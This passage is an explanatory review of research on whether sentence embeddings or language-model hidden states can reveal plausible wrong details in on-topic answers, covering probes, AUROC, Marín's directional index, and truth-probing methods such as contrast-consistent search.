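# Can a model's representations reveal a wrong detail in an on-topic answer?

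## What a wrong detail in an on-topic answer is, and what it would mean to detect it

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The text is usually fluent whether or not it is accurate. Researchers call false or unsupported statements in it hallucinations, a term that covers very different kinds of mistakes.

A within-frame error is a wrong detail in an answer whose topic, vocabulary and form are right. A model makes this error if it says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Sydney is an Australian city, as the question requires, but the capital is Canberra. The term adapts a phrase from Marín's *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (2026), which describes factual errors "within correct conceptual frames". The definition concerns only the text and the facts, so it leaves open whether anything inside the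 model reflects the mistake.

Longer answers can go wrong in the same way throughout. For a set of test cases, Marín had a non-expert answer questions from memory. One question was about the Roth IRA, a US retirement account that savers fund from income they have already paid tax on. The answer described a flat 15% tax on withdrawals and compulsory withdrawals at 65. Marín also lists pre-tax contributions, employer matching and made-up annual limits as inventions that fit the same pattern. According to the IRS, the US tax agency, savers cannot deduct their contributions, qualified withdrawals are tax-free, and the money can stay in the account for as long as the owner lives. *IRS raises 401(k) contribution limit by $1,000 for 2027* (Stimson, 2026) reports that the basic annual limit is $7,500 for 2027. But the wrong answer uses the words a correct one would use (contributions, distributions,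 deductions, surcharge), so a reader who does not already know the rules finds nothing odd in it.

Two other failures resemble a wrong detail in an on-topic answer. One is ignoring a document the user supplied. For example, a tenant pastes in a lease and asks how much notice it requires, and the model recites the usual rules for tenancies. Its statement may be true of most leases, but anyone can detect the failure by comparing the answer with the lease. The other is bringing in something that does not belong to the subject, such as an institution that does not exist. The person in Marín's test did this when asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works. The tool cuts DNA, but the answer described the repair of misfolded proteins, using words like "chaperones" and "refolding". Those words are a clue to the error because correct explanations of gene editing rarely contain them.

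"Sydney" offers neither kind of help. There is no document to compare it with and no stray vocabulary.

But an answer can get the mechanism wrong and still stay within the frame. Asked about GROUP BY, a database command that gathers rows sharing a value, the same person described a way of splitting a query across several machines. That mechanism is wrong, but the answer talks about clauses and tables, as a correct answer would. The border is not sharp, because it depends on how far the wording strays from what a correct answer would use.

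### Two kinds of representation

If the visible text gives no clue, a detector might look at the vectors (lists of numbers) that a model computes from the text. Two kinds of vector matter here.

A sentence embedding is one vector that a separate encoder model computes from a finished text. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which the encoder computes a vector for every token in its context, then combines these, for instance by averaging, into a single vector of fixed size. The encoders in Marín's experiments return 384 or 768 numbers, whether the input is one word or a paragraph. Developers train the encoder on matching texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and on texts that don't match. Training moves the vectors of matching texts closer together and those of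 other texts further apart. The angle between two vectors can then be used to measure how closely the texts are related, which is why search engines use embeddings.

Hidden states are the vectors a language model computes as it processes or generates text. Tokens pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every token position. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this update as a running sum, in which the new vector is the old one plus the outputs of two components. The attention component brings in information from other positions in the text. The other component, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately, and researchers have often traced the retrieval of facts to it.

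An answer has many hidden states, so a researcher has to choose which to use. A model with 32 layers that reads a 50-token answer produces 33 vectors per token, counting the input layer, or 1,650 in all. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes two common choices, the state at the last token, which draws on everything before it, and the average over all tokens of the response. The choice matters for a within-frame error such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney". In a model that works from left to right, the state at "is" comes when the model is about to produce the city's name, while the state at "Sydney" already includes that word. An average over a long answer mixes the one wrong token with hundreds that aren't wrong.

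The more important difference is that a sentence embedding depends only on the finished text, while hidden states are intermediate results of the computation that produced it. If two models both answer "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, the encoder returns the same vector for both answers. But one model might give "Canberra" whenever the question is worded slightly differently, while the other never learned the fact. Their hidden states may well differ, because only one of them has learned the right answer.

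Zhang and colleagues explain that most encoders now start out as pretrained language models, so an encoder may still have learned something about Australia. But that knowledge helps only if it affects the single vector that remains after pooling and training. In a mixed arrangement, a second language model reads the finished answer, and the researcher takes hidden states from that second model. It might have learned a fact that the model that wrote the answer lacked.

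In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) define what a model "knows" in a measurable way that doesn't imply belief or awareness. They say a model knows a verdict to the degree that a simple classifier can predict the verdict from the model's hidden states, and expresses it to the degree that the model's answer predicts the verdict.

### Probes and AUROC

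The simple classifier is a probe: a small classifier trained on hidden states or embeddings to predict a label, here whether an answer is correct. The plainest kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and treats the sum as a score:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the vector, w is the list of weights, and b is the constant. To fit a probe, a researcher collects answers, marks each as correct or wrong, records their vectors, and uses an algorithm to find the weights that best separate the two groups. The researcher then tests the probe on answers that were not used to fit it.

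A high score on the test shows that the label is decodable from the vectors, but not what the probe picked up. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may instead be detecting which word is present. Something similar could easily happen with capitals. People who get a capital wrong often name the country's largest city, so a data set of wrong answers might be full of Sydney, Istanbul and São Paulo. A probe trained on it could learn to classify large, famous cities as wrong. It would do well on Australia, Turkey and Brazil, but would misclassify Tokyo, the correct answer for Japan.

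Barez and colleagues recommend a standard safeguard called a control task, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If the difference is small, the probe may have enough capacity to fit any labels. The control does not catch the largest-city shortcut, because that shortcut is a real regularity in the data and disappears when the labels are random. A low score is also ambiguous, because the information may be missing or may be present in a form too complicated for a linear probe.

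Most of the experiments report their results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) describes this as the chance that a probe scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a probe scores three correct answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three wrong answers 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one.

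| Score of the correct answer | Wrong answers that score lower | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.3, 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2 | 2 |

Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. A tie would count as half a pair.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all six scores leaves it at 0.78, although a rule that accepts every answer scoring above 0.5 would now reject all of them. An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher than correct ones.

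AUROC also doesn't account for how common errors are. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a detector that flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones will flag 40 wrong answers and 95 correct ones. Fewer than a third of the answers it flags are wrong, even though its AUROC could be above 0.9.

The choice of answer pairs also matters. Kirin distinguishes comparing answers to different questions from comparing answers to the same question. Across questions, a probe can succeed by recognizing hard questions, since answers to hard questions are more often wrong. When "Canberra" and "Sydney" answer the same question, the probe can't use difficulty to rank "Canberra" higher. Comparisons within a question are therefore more informative about within-frame errors.

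### Four meanings of "detectable"

Researchers can mean at least four things when they report that an error is detectable, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from switching between those meanings.

The weakest claim is that *the detail is encoded*, meaning that one can recover from the vector that the answer named Sydney and not Canberra. This is usually easy to show, because the two answers contain different words and most models will turn them into at least slightly different vectors. Even if a classifier recovers the city every time, detecting the error also requires knowing that Canberra is the capital.

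A stronger claim is that *correctness is decodable on similar data*, meaning that a probe trained on labeled answers from one data set can separate correct from wrong among other answers from the same set. Even this claim is easy to test badly. Kirin reports that leakage had inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model. Each source item had produced several rows of data, and a random split put closely related rows in both the training and test data. Splitting by question removes that problem, but the training and test answers still share their subject matter, their phrasing and whatever shortcuts the data set contains.

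The claim that *the decoder transfers* means that it works on new data without retraining. For example, a probe fitted on capitals would have to flag wrong drug doses or the 15% tax in the Roth IRA answer. A probe that relies on the largest-city shortcut would fail this test. Passing is better evidence that the probe reads truth, but not proof, because both data sets could share some other cue, such as wrong answers being shorter.

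Finally, a researcher may claim that *the decoder adds information* beyond the visible text and the model's own probabilities. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, sort detectors by the access they need. Black-box detectors work from the text, gray-box detectors also use the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens, and white-box detectors read the hidden states. The authors then measure what the last step is worth:

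gain = AUROC(text, probabilities and hidden states) − AUROC(text and probabilities)

If text and probabilities together score 0.80 and adding hidden states raises the score to 0.82, the gain from hidden states is 0.02, even if a probe on the hidden states alone scores 0.81.

The model's probabilities belong in the comparison because a wrong answer can hide a good deal of information. At its final step a language model converts the last hidden state into a score for each possible token, and under the simplest setting it writes the token with the highest score. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) states what this implies. Let Z be the correct answer, R the last hidden state, S the scores and A the answer the model gives. Since S comes from R, and A from S, uncertainty about Z can only stay the same or grow along the way:

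H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | A)

H stands for entropy, the uncertainty that remains about Z once the quantity after the bar is known. A toy example in the same paper shows how much information can be lost at the last step. There are two possible answers, 0 and 1, each correct half the time. The model always gives option 0 a score of 0, and gives option 1 a score of −2 when 0 is correct and −1 when 1 is correct. Option 0 always wins, so the model's answer is useless, but option 1's score always reveals which option is correct. A probe that beats the model's answer in such a case has only found information that was already in the scores.

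For this reason, Villuri and colleagues judge a probe by a stricter standard than chance. They compare it with everything available without access to the model's internals: the answer's text, the difficulty of the task, the margin between the model's scores for YES and NO, and the output of an independent text encoder. A sentence embedding can therefore be the detector in one experiment and the baseline for hidden states in another.

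Establishing one of these claims does not establish the others. A probe might transfer well but add no information beyond the text, or add some on one data set and fail on the next. None of the claims shows that the model itself uses what the probe finds, a limit of the method that *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats as well established. Testing for use requires an intervention. Barez and colleagues describe one in which the researcher removes the probe's direction from the hidden state and checks whether the model's output changes. If it changes, the information probably mattered, but an unchanged output is inconclusive because the model may have a second copy elsewhere.

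### Three views

Marín holds that sentence embeddings cannot show a within-frame error, because training makes the encoder place texts by shared topic and wording, whether or not they are true. Others hold that a language model's hidden states do encode whether a statement is true. They can cite, for example, the classifier of Bürger and colleagues, which told true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, according to Keller and Eisenmann (2026) in *Understanding Large Language Models*. The third view is that hidden states show only whether the model is recalling something it learned about the subject, so "Sydney", if it comes from a strong learned link with Australia, produces hidden states much like those for "Canberra".

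## The view that sentence embeddings cannot show the error

Marín bases his argument on contrastive training, the usual way of teaching a sentence encoder to place matching texts close together and other texts further apart. The measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, writes out a common version of the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

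loss = −log [ exp(s(A, P)/τ) / Σ exp(s(A, D)/τ) ]

A is the text, P is its match and s is the cosine similarity. The sum runs over each text D, which includes P and all the texts that do not match A. The constant τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. The loss falls when P moves closer to A or the non-matching texts move away from A. The formula does not take into account whether P is true. P counts as a match only because someone paired it with A in the training data.

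In practice, Marín argues, matching texts share vocabulary, names and sentence structure, so the encoder learns to place texts by those features. A correct answer and a within-frame error share nearly all of these features, so training places them close together. For the question about Australia's capital, he predicts that the step from the question's vector to the vector for "Sydney" is statistically indistinguishable from the step to "Canberra".

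That prediction could be wrong even if the formula is right. People who assemble question-and-answer data mostly pair questions with correct answers, so a question about Australia's capital will probably appear with passages about Canberra more often than with claims that the capital is Sydney. Training could then move the question's embedding closer to the embeddings of passages about Canberra. The embeddings would reflect which answer is correct because of how the pairs were chosen, even though the loss has no term for truth.

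### The plausibility region and the directional index

To make the argument testable, Marín scales every vector to length 1, so that all texts lie on a sphere. He defines a question's plausibility region as the set of vectors of all on-topic answers, meaning those that share vocabulary, named entities and sentence structure with correct ones. He sorts hallucinations by where their vectors fall. An answer that ignores a supplied document tends to be closer to the question than to the document. An answer that invents an institution or a mechanism falls outside the plausibility region, while a within-frame error, which he calls type III, falls inside it.

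His main measurement is the directional index, Γ:

δ(q, r) = (r − q) / ‖r − q‖

Γ(q, r) = δ(q, r) · μ

Here q and r are the vectors of the question and the answer, and δ is the direction from q to r. He gets μ by averaging these directions over a reference set of questions with verified answers and scaling the result to length 1. Γ therefore ranges from −1 to 1, and it is high when δ points in the direction typical of correct answers. An invented mechanism should lower Γ because it brings in foreign vocabulary, but a within-frame error should give about the same Γ as a correct answer.

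The label "type III" is easy to confuse with "type 3" in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (Korun, 2026). Korun studies the fixed vectors that a model stores for individual tokens, sorted into 40 clusters, and uses "type 3" for a query that lands where there is no cluster. The expected result is erratic or nonsensical text, which is close to the opposite of a plausible wrong detail.

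### Close together, but not identical

To illustrate what Marín's argument rules out, suppose an encoder returns only four numbers. The first measures the frame that both answers share, the next two indicate which city the answer names, and the last indicates whether the text is a question.

| Text | Shared frame | Canberra | Sydney | Question form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.98 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
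| "The capital is Sydney" | 0.98 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| "What is the capital of Australia?" | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

All three vectors have length 1, up to rounding. The cosine between the two answers is 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.96. The cosine between each answer and the question is 0.98 × 0.8, or 0.78, so both answers are equally close to the question. The directional index doesn't distinguish them either. If the reference set covers many subjects, the average direction μ has almost no component along these two cities, so Γ is 0.95 for both.

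But a linear probe with weights 0, 1, −1 and 0 gives "Canberra" a score of 0.2 and "Sydney" a score of −0.2. It can separate them because their vectors are close but not identical. Real embeddings keep much of this detail, and researchers have reconstructed short texts from them almost word for word.

That success does little to show that a general detector is possible. The weights work because whoever chose them already knew the capital, and they are useless for Turkey, where the relevant components would be Ankara and Istanbul. A general detector needs a component that correct answers share and wrong ones lack, across countries and preferably across subjects. Marín gives a reason to doubt that contrastive training creates one, but he calls this prediction a working hypothesis and a formal proof an open problem.

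The plausibility region contains answers that share vocabulary, names and structure, so a within-frame error belongs there almost by definition. But a line can still separate two points in the same region, so this definition doesn't establish that embeddings cannot show the error. Marín makes the narrower prediction that correct and wrong answers are not separable "by angular geometry", which covers cosine similarity and Γ but not every classifier that someone might train on the vectors.

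### The test on common misconceptions

Marín tests the prediction on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, each with a truthful answer and a false one that reflects a common misconception. He compares his measurements with a linear probe (a logistic regression on the embeddings) and with an entailment classifier, which is trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

| Method | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
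|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the question | 0.365 | 0.340–0.392 |
| Directional index, held-out answers | 0.535 | 0.473–0.600 |
| Directional index, all answers | 0.579 | 0.551–0.607 |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 0.731 | 0.706–0.756 |
| Entailment classifier | 0.311 | 0.286–0.336 |

The held-out row is the fairer test of Γ. He computed the reference direction from 80% of the data and scored the remaining 20%, rotating the split until he had scored every pair. The result is consistent with guessing, as he predicted, though the interval is wide enough to allow a weak signal. When he included the truthful answers being tested in computing the direction, the score rose to 0.579, which he attributes to leakage.

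Cosine similarity scores 0.365 here because false answers usually sit closer to the question than truthful ones do. A detector that picked the more distant answer would score 0.635, so the embeddings do differ systematically, but nobody could know in advance which direction to use. On HaluEval, a benchmark of false answers written by ChatGPT, Marín finds that plain cosine similarity works in the ordinary direction, with truthful answers closer to the question, and reaches 0.941. Because the direction changes from one data set to the next, cosine similarity must be tracking something other than truth.

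The logistic regression is the hardest result for his view to explain, since 0.731 is well above chance. Marín attributes it to writing style. Truthful answers in TruthfulQA tend to be longer and hedged, while false ones tend to be shorter and blunter, and a classifier with 768 input features can detect that difference. This explanation is quite likely right, at least in part. If short, confident sentences echo the question more closely, it would also help explain why cosine and entailment both favor the false answers.

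He infers this explanation from the data but does not test it. He reports no TruthfulQA results for true and false answers of the same length, and no comparison of the regression with a classifier given only length and hedging words. The 0.731 could therefore come entirely from style or partly from something else.

TruthfulQA is also an imperfect stand-in for within-frame errors. For its question about what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the truthful answer is that they pass through your digestive system, and a false one is that you grow watermelons in your stomach. Both are on topic, but they differ in far more than one detail. A failure to separate such pairs is fairly strong evidence against Γ, since the encoder had many differing words to use. A success, like that of the regression, is only weak evidence about answers that differ in a single detail, such as "Sydney" and "Canberra".

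The entailment classifier's AUROC on TruthfulQA also changed between versions of the paper, from 0.539 (slightly above chance) in an earlier version to 0.311 (below chance) in the version of May 2026. Marín's current conclusion that within-frame errors actively mislead entailment classifiers depends entirely on the newer figure.

### Wrong answers that a person wrote

Most benchmarks get their false answers from a language model told to write something false. Marín suspects that such text carries traces of the instruction, and that detectors learn those traces. So he had a person who did not know the answers write them, a procedure borrowed from clinical psychology. This non-expert wrote 212 answers, including the Roth IRA one, across nine fields from Python programming to medicine. Marín paired each with a verified answer of similar length. The wrong answers averaged 57.3 words and the correct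 ones 55.6, which removes length as an easy clue.

He counts an error as detected if the correct answer is closer to the question than the wrong one is. Guessing would succeed half the time. Across four encoders, the detection rate was 69–78% on the human-written answers and 88–97% on a sample of 500 pairs from HaluEval. The HaluEval pairs are easier partly because the two answers in each pair differ more. The cosine between the correct and wrong answers ranged from 0.10 to 0.78 depending on the encoder, compared with 0.72 to 0.92 for the human-written pairs.

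Calling this "detection" overstates what the procedure does, because it needs the correct answer for comparison and so can't be used when that answer is unknown. The rate measures whether embeddings tend to rank a correct answer above a wrong one for the same question. Because both answers are to the same question, its difficulty can't help to tell them apart.

By that measure, 69–78% is a good deal better than nothing. Marín explains this by saying that many of the 212 answers are not within-frame errors. In fields where answers follow a fixed template, the non-expert kept to it, as in the GROUP BY answer, and the rate was 56.9%. The rate was 87.8% in fields where answers state how the world works, because the wrong answers there often brought in foreign vocabulary, as the CRISPR answer did. This contrast is the best evidence for his view, because it runs in the predicted direction within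 one data set by one writer. Relying on one writer is also its main weakness, since another person, or someone writing in another language, might make up answers differently.

Another comparison in the same experiment fits the argument less well. Marín had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write false answers to the same 212 questions. These were closer to the correct answers than the human-written ones were, with cosines of 0.86 to 0.96, but they were no harder to detect, as they should have been if shared neighborhoods hid errors. The detection rate was 73–76%. With the encoder gte-small, the correct and false answers had an average cosine of 0.955, and their similarities to the question differed by only 0.006 on average, yet the correct answer was closer to the question in 73.6% of pairs. Small differences can evidently be consistent. It is unclear whether this one reflects correctness or the trace of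 an instruction to write something false.

Results on other data sets are mixed. On ExpertQA, where specialists marked inaccurate claims, Γ scored 0.243 higher in AUROC than the entailment classifier. On WikiBio, a set of short biographies by an older model, GPT-3, it scored 0.131 lower. Marín says this is because WikiBio's annotators marked every wrong detail, while Γ can catch only errors that leave the frame. That may be so, but sorting errors into types after seeing which ones Γ missed can explain almost any result. A stronger test would have annotators sort the errors by type before anyone computes a score.

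Embedding detectors can also fail in systems that retrieve documents and answer from them. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) finds that the scores of faithful and false answers separate completely when the false answers are correct answers to other questions. On HaluEval, the scores overlapped substantially, and 87% of the false answers were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences. By contrast, HaluEval was the easy case in Marín's experiment. The results most likely differ because Marín's detector compares answers with the question instead of a retrieved document.

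### Swapped names, numbers and negations

A more direct test of Marín's premise is to change one detail in a text and measure how far its vector moves. Adeola did this with 83,263 passages from encyclopedias, scientific abstracts and short stories. A language model wrote two variants of each passage. One was a near-copy with a single altered fact, such as a beryllium surface where the original has magnesium. The other kept every fact but reworded the passage at greater length. An encoder that prioritized facts would place the rewording closer to the original than the near-copy.

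The encoder tested, a small one with 80 million parameters, placed the altered copy closer to the original than the faithful rewording in 99.58% of 8,327 cases. The average cosine with the original was 0.9919 for the altered copy and 0.8269 for the rewording. The comparison was uneven, since the rewordings averaged 574 words and the originals 116. But the 0.9919 doesn't depend on the rewordings, and it means that one wrong fact barely changes the vector for a passage of about a hundred words.

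Numbers cause similar trouble in short texts. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differ only in a number, in this case whether an investor owns 20% or 5%. Averaged over 13 encoders and 18 ways of writing the numbers, the correct answer was closer to the question 54% of the time. MiniLM-L6, which Marín also uses, scored 50.6% on the basic version of the test. None of the other experiments comes closer to a pure within-frame swap. The test is easier than the Australian case in one respect, because it requires no knowledge of the world beyond the fact that 20 is more than 15.

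The same test shows that the weakness varies. Encoders built on large language models averaged 56%, compared with 51% for older designs, and one of them, NV-Embed-v2, reached 74.2% on numbers such as 0.8. Deng and colleagues suspect that these encoders benefit from what the language model learned before it was converted into an encoder.

Sentence embeddings are better at detecting changes in meaning than changes in numbers, at least in single sentences. In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) took pairs of paraphrases and altered one sentence so that it kept most of its wording but changed its meaning. "The snake bites the tiger", for example, became "The tiger bites the snake". Across 29 encoders, the altered sentence was rated at least as similar to the original as the true paraphrase in 31% of cases when the change replaced a word with its opposite, 29% when it added a negation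 and 21% when it swapped roles. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) examines the weakness with negation and proposes an added component to reduce it.

Error rates of 20–30% are far below 99.58%. Text length probably explains much of the difference, because one changed word is a larger share of a sentence than of a paragraph, and the paraphrases were not five times as long as the originals. The choice of encoder also matters. The best of the 29 was sentence-t5-large, with a combined score of 0.87 out of 1, and it led on every kind of alteration in the harder half of the test. It is also the main encoder in Marín's argument for blindness, although the four he compared on the human-written answers do not include it.

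Training can also make an encoder more sensitive to swapped facts. Adeola retrained the small encoder with the loss given earlier, using each faithful rewording as the match and each altered copy as a text to push away. The average cosine for altered copies fell from 0.9919 to 0.9495, and the share of cases in which the faithful rewording scored higher than the altered copy rose from 0.42% to 29.37%. Adeola acknowledges that some of the gain may come from differences in length or style between the rewordings and the altered copies. Retraining also made the encoder more likely to give a false text a high score when it contained familiar names. For a news article and a summary that named the right footballers but made false claims about one of them, the similarity rose from 0.41 to 0.89.

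Even a perfect score on such tests would not settle the Australian question. Adeola's test and *Sentence Smith* give the encoder a correct text for comparison, and in the numerical test the question determines which answer is right. Reliably detecting the change from magnesium to beryllium would still not establish which metal the physicists had studied.

### Asking the same question many times

Marín uses only one answer per question because sampling a model repeatedly takes a lot of compute. Others reply that this discards the most useful evidence. If a model gives the same answer to one question every time but several different answers to another, the answers to the second question are more suspect, even if each looks fine on its own.

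Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) studied this with sentence embeddings in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*. They call the method APORIA in the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They asked ten models with at most 32 billion parameters for precise facts about 100 recurring events in 2020 and in 2022, and collected 150 answers to each question from each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the 300,000 answers as correct, wrong or an admission of ignorance. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 87.9% of a sample of 1,000. The researchers kept only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

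The hypothesis was that correct answers cluster tightly, since there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The embeddings supported this only weakly. On average, a correct and a wrong answer to the same question were just 1.13 times as far apart as two answers from the same group. The difference was statistically significant for most questions, but the two groups overlapped too much to tell correct answers from wrong ones by distance alone.

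So the authors added labels. For each question and model, they computed the Fisher direction, the line along which the averages of two labeled groups lie furthest apart relative to the spread within each group:

v ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹ (m₁ − m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average vectors of the correct and the wrong answers, S measures the spread within the groups, I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. The ratio rose from 1.13 to 7.26 along this line. This increase overstates how well the method works, because each vector has 384 components and there are at most 150 answers per question, so a fitted line can separate almost any two groups. A more informative result is that the method, trained on two-thirds of the answers to a question, classified the remaining third with 87.2% accuracy. Most of the benefit required only 30 to 60 labels.

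This applies the probe from the toy case to real data. Once someone has labeled a few dozen answers to a question, a classifier can usually sort the rest from their embeddings, so the embeddings must differ between right and wrong answers. But the labels already contain the fact in question. A classifier that has seen thirty answers marked right or wrong may only need to recognize which name or date goes with which mark. A detector for new errors would need a direction fitted on one question to work on another, which Ricco and colleagues did not test. Their method saves labor in annotating many answers to known questions.

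A detector without labels has to rely on the spread of the sampled answers alone. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) describes a method that links all the sampled answers in a graph by the similarity of their embeddings and computes an entropy from the graph. The entropy is high when the answers scatter and low when they agree. Older versions compared the answers with an entailment model, which has to be run separately on every pair.

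Replacing that model with embeddings brings back the problem of swapped details. Suppose a model says "Canberra" half the time and "Sydney" the other half. With the toy vectors, two answers drawn at random have an average cosine of 0.98, compared with 1 if the model always gave the same city. Ordinary variation in phrasing could easily hide a difference that small. Spread in embedding space works best when the wrong answers differ from the right one by more than one word.

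No measure of spread helps when the model makes the same mistake every time. If it has learned a strong link between Australia and Sydney, it may produce the same associated hallucination, such as naming Sydney as the capital, in all 150 samples. Those answers will cluster as tightly as correct ones would. Ricco and colleagues excluded such questions by requiring each model to get some of its answers to each question right.

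## The view that a model's hidden states encode whether a statement is true

The contrastive loss used to train sentence embeddings has no term for truth, but Azaria and Mitchell (2023) argue in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* that next-token prediction, the task language models are trained on, rewards a model for keeping track of truth. For example, a text is likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" by calling the idea an old misconception, but more likely to follow "The Earth orbits the sun" by turning to the other planets. A model whose hidden states differ between the two cases can predict the next words better. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) reproduced this effect in a one-layer toy model in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*.

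A model's hidden states could encode whether a statement is true even if the model sometimes writes false sentences. Azaria and Mitchell point out that a model writes one token at a time and can't take any back. One of their examples begins "Tiztoutine is a town in Africa located in the republic of". Many African countries have names that start with "Republic of", so those words are a likely choice, but Tiztoutine is in Morocco, which is a kingdom. After "republic of", the model has no correct way to finish the sentence, and it writes "Niger". The hidden state at the end of the sentence could still differ from the state after a true one.

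### The first probes for truth

To test this, Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. For every topic except general science, they made false sentences by replacing the correct value with one from another row of the same table. "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", which is a within-frame error. They ran the sentences through two models of about 7 billion parameters, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b, and trained a small neural network to classify sentences as true or false from the hidden states. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorizing facts about the test topic.

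| Method | Cities | Elements | Average of six topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on LLaMA2-7b, layer 16 | 92% | 69% | 83% |
| Probe on OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | 81% | 62% | 71% |
| Same classifier on BERT embeddings | 54% | 56% | 54% |
| Asking OPT-6.7b, with three labeled examples | 54% | 57% | 54% |

Guessing would be about 50% accurate. The results for the two probes are slightly inflated because they come from the best of five layers, but even the worst layers averaged 64% for OPT and 71% for LLaMA2. In a control with random labels, the classifier's accuracy on its own training data fell from 86.4% to 62.5%, so it can't fit just any labels.

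The BERT row compares hidden states with sentence embeddings, and the hidden states do much better. But BERT is an older and much smaller model that may never have learned most of these facts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the kind of vector and how much from what each model learned. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that what the models learned also explains the differences between topics, since the training data probably covered cities more than chemical elements.

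The probe did less well on sentences that a model had generated, the test closest to the practical problem of catching a model's own mistakes. OPT-6.7b generated 245 factual statements, which three people then checked. The probe classified 56–64% of them correctly, depending on the layer, partly because it labeled too many of them true. When Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the statements to choose a stricter threshold, accuracy on the rest rose to a still modest 65–71%, compared with 57% for BERT.

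Such a probe needs labels, so someone has to know which statements are true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had already proposed a method that doesn't need labels, called contrast-consistent search. It looks for a truth direction, meaning a direction in hidden-state space along which true and false statements separate, using only the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

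The method starts with yes-or-no questions, such as "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" It adds "Yes" to one copy of each question and "No" to another, and records the model's hidden state for both. The two states differ because the last words differ, and also because one answer is correct and the other is wrong. To remove the first difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then converts each state into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" copy and p⁻ for the "No" copy. Training adjusts the probe to reduce this loss, averaged over all the questions:

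loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement.

| p⁺ ("Yes" is true) | p⁻ ("No" is true) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
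| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same loss, although one probe labels the claim that Sydney is the capital false and the other labels it true. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both readings on each test and kept the better one. Any other property that flips between the two copies would also satisfy the loss, but Burns and colleagues argue that few such properties exist.

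"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search on ten data sets with six models, leaving one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the data. The method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favoring one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In another test, each prompt began with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of the probe on its hidden states went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The view predicts this pattern, in which the output changes and the internal signal does not. However, the pattern appeared clearly in only one model, and the paper notes that the prefix may have hurt the output simply by being unusual.

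These data sets are mostly tasks such as judging whether a review is positive or identifying the topic of a news story. Results on them show that a probe can find useful directions without labels, but the data sets contain few errors like "Sydney".

### Statements that differ only in a place name

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built data that comes much closer to an on-topic answer with a wrong detail. One data set fills the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" with cities of more than 500,000 people. It includes the true sentence "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" and the false one "The city of Baghdad is in China".

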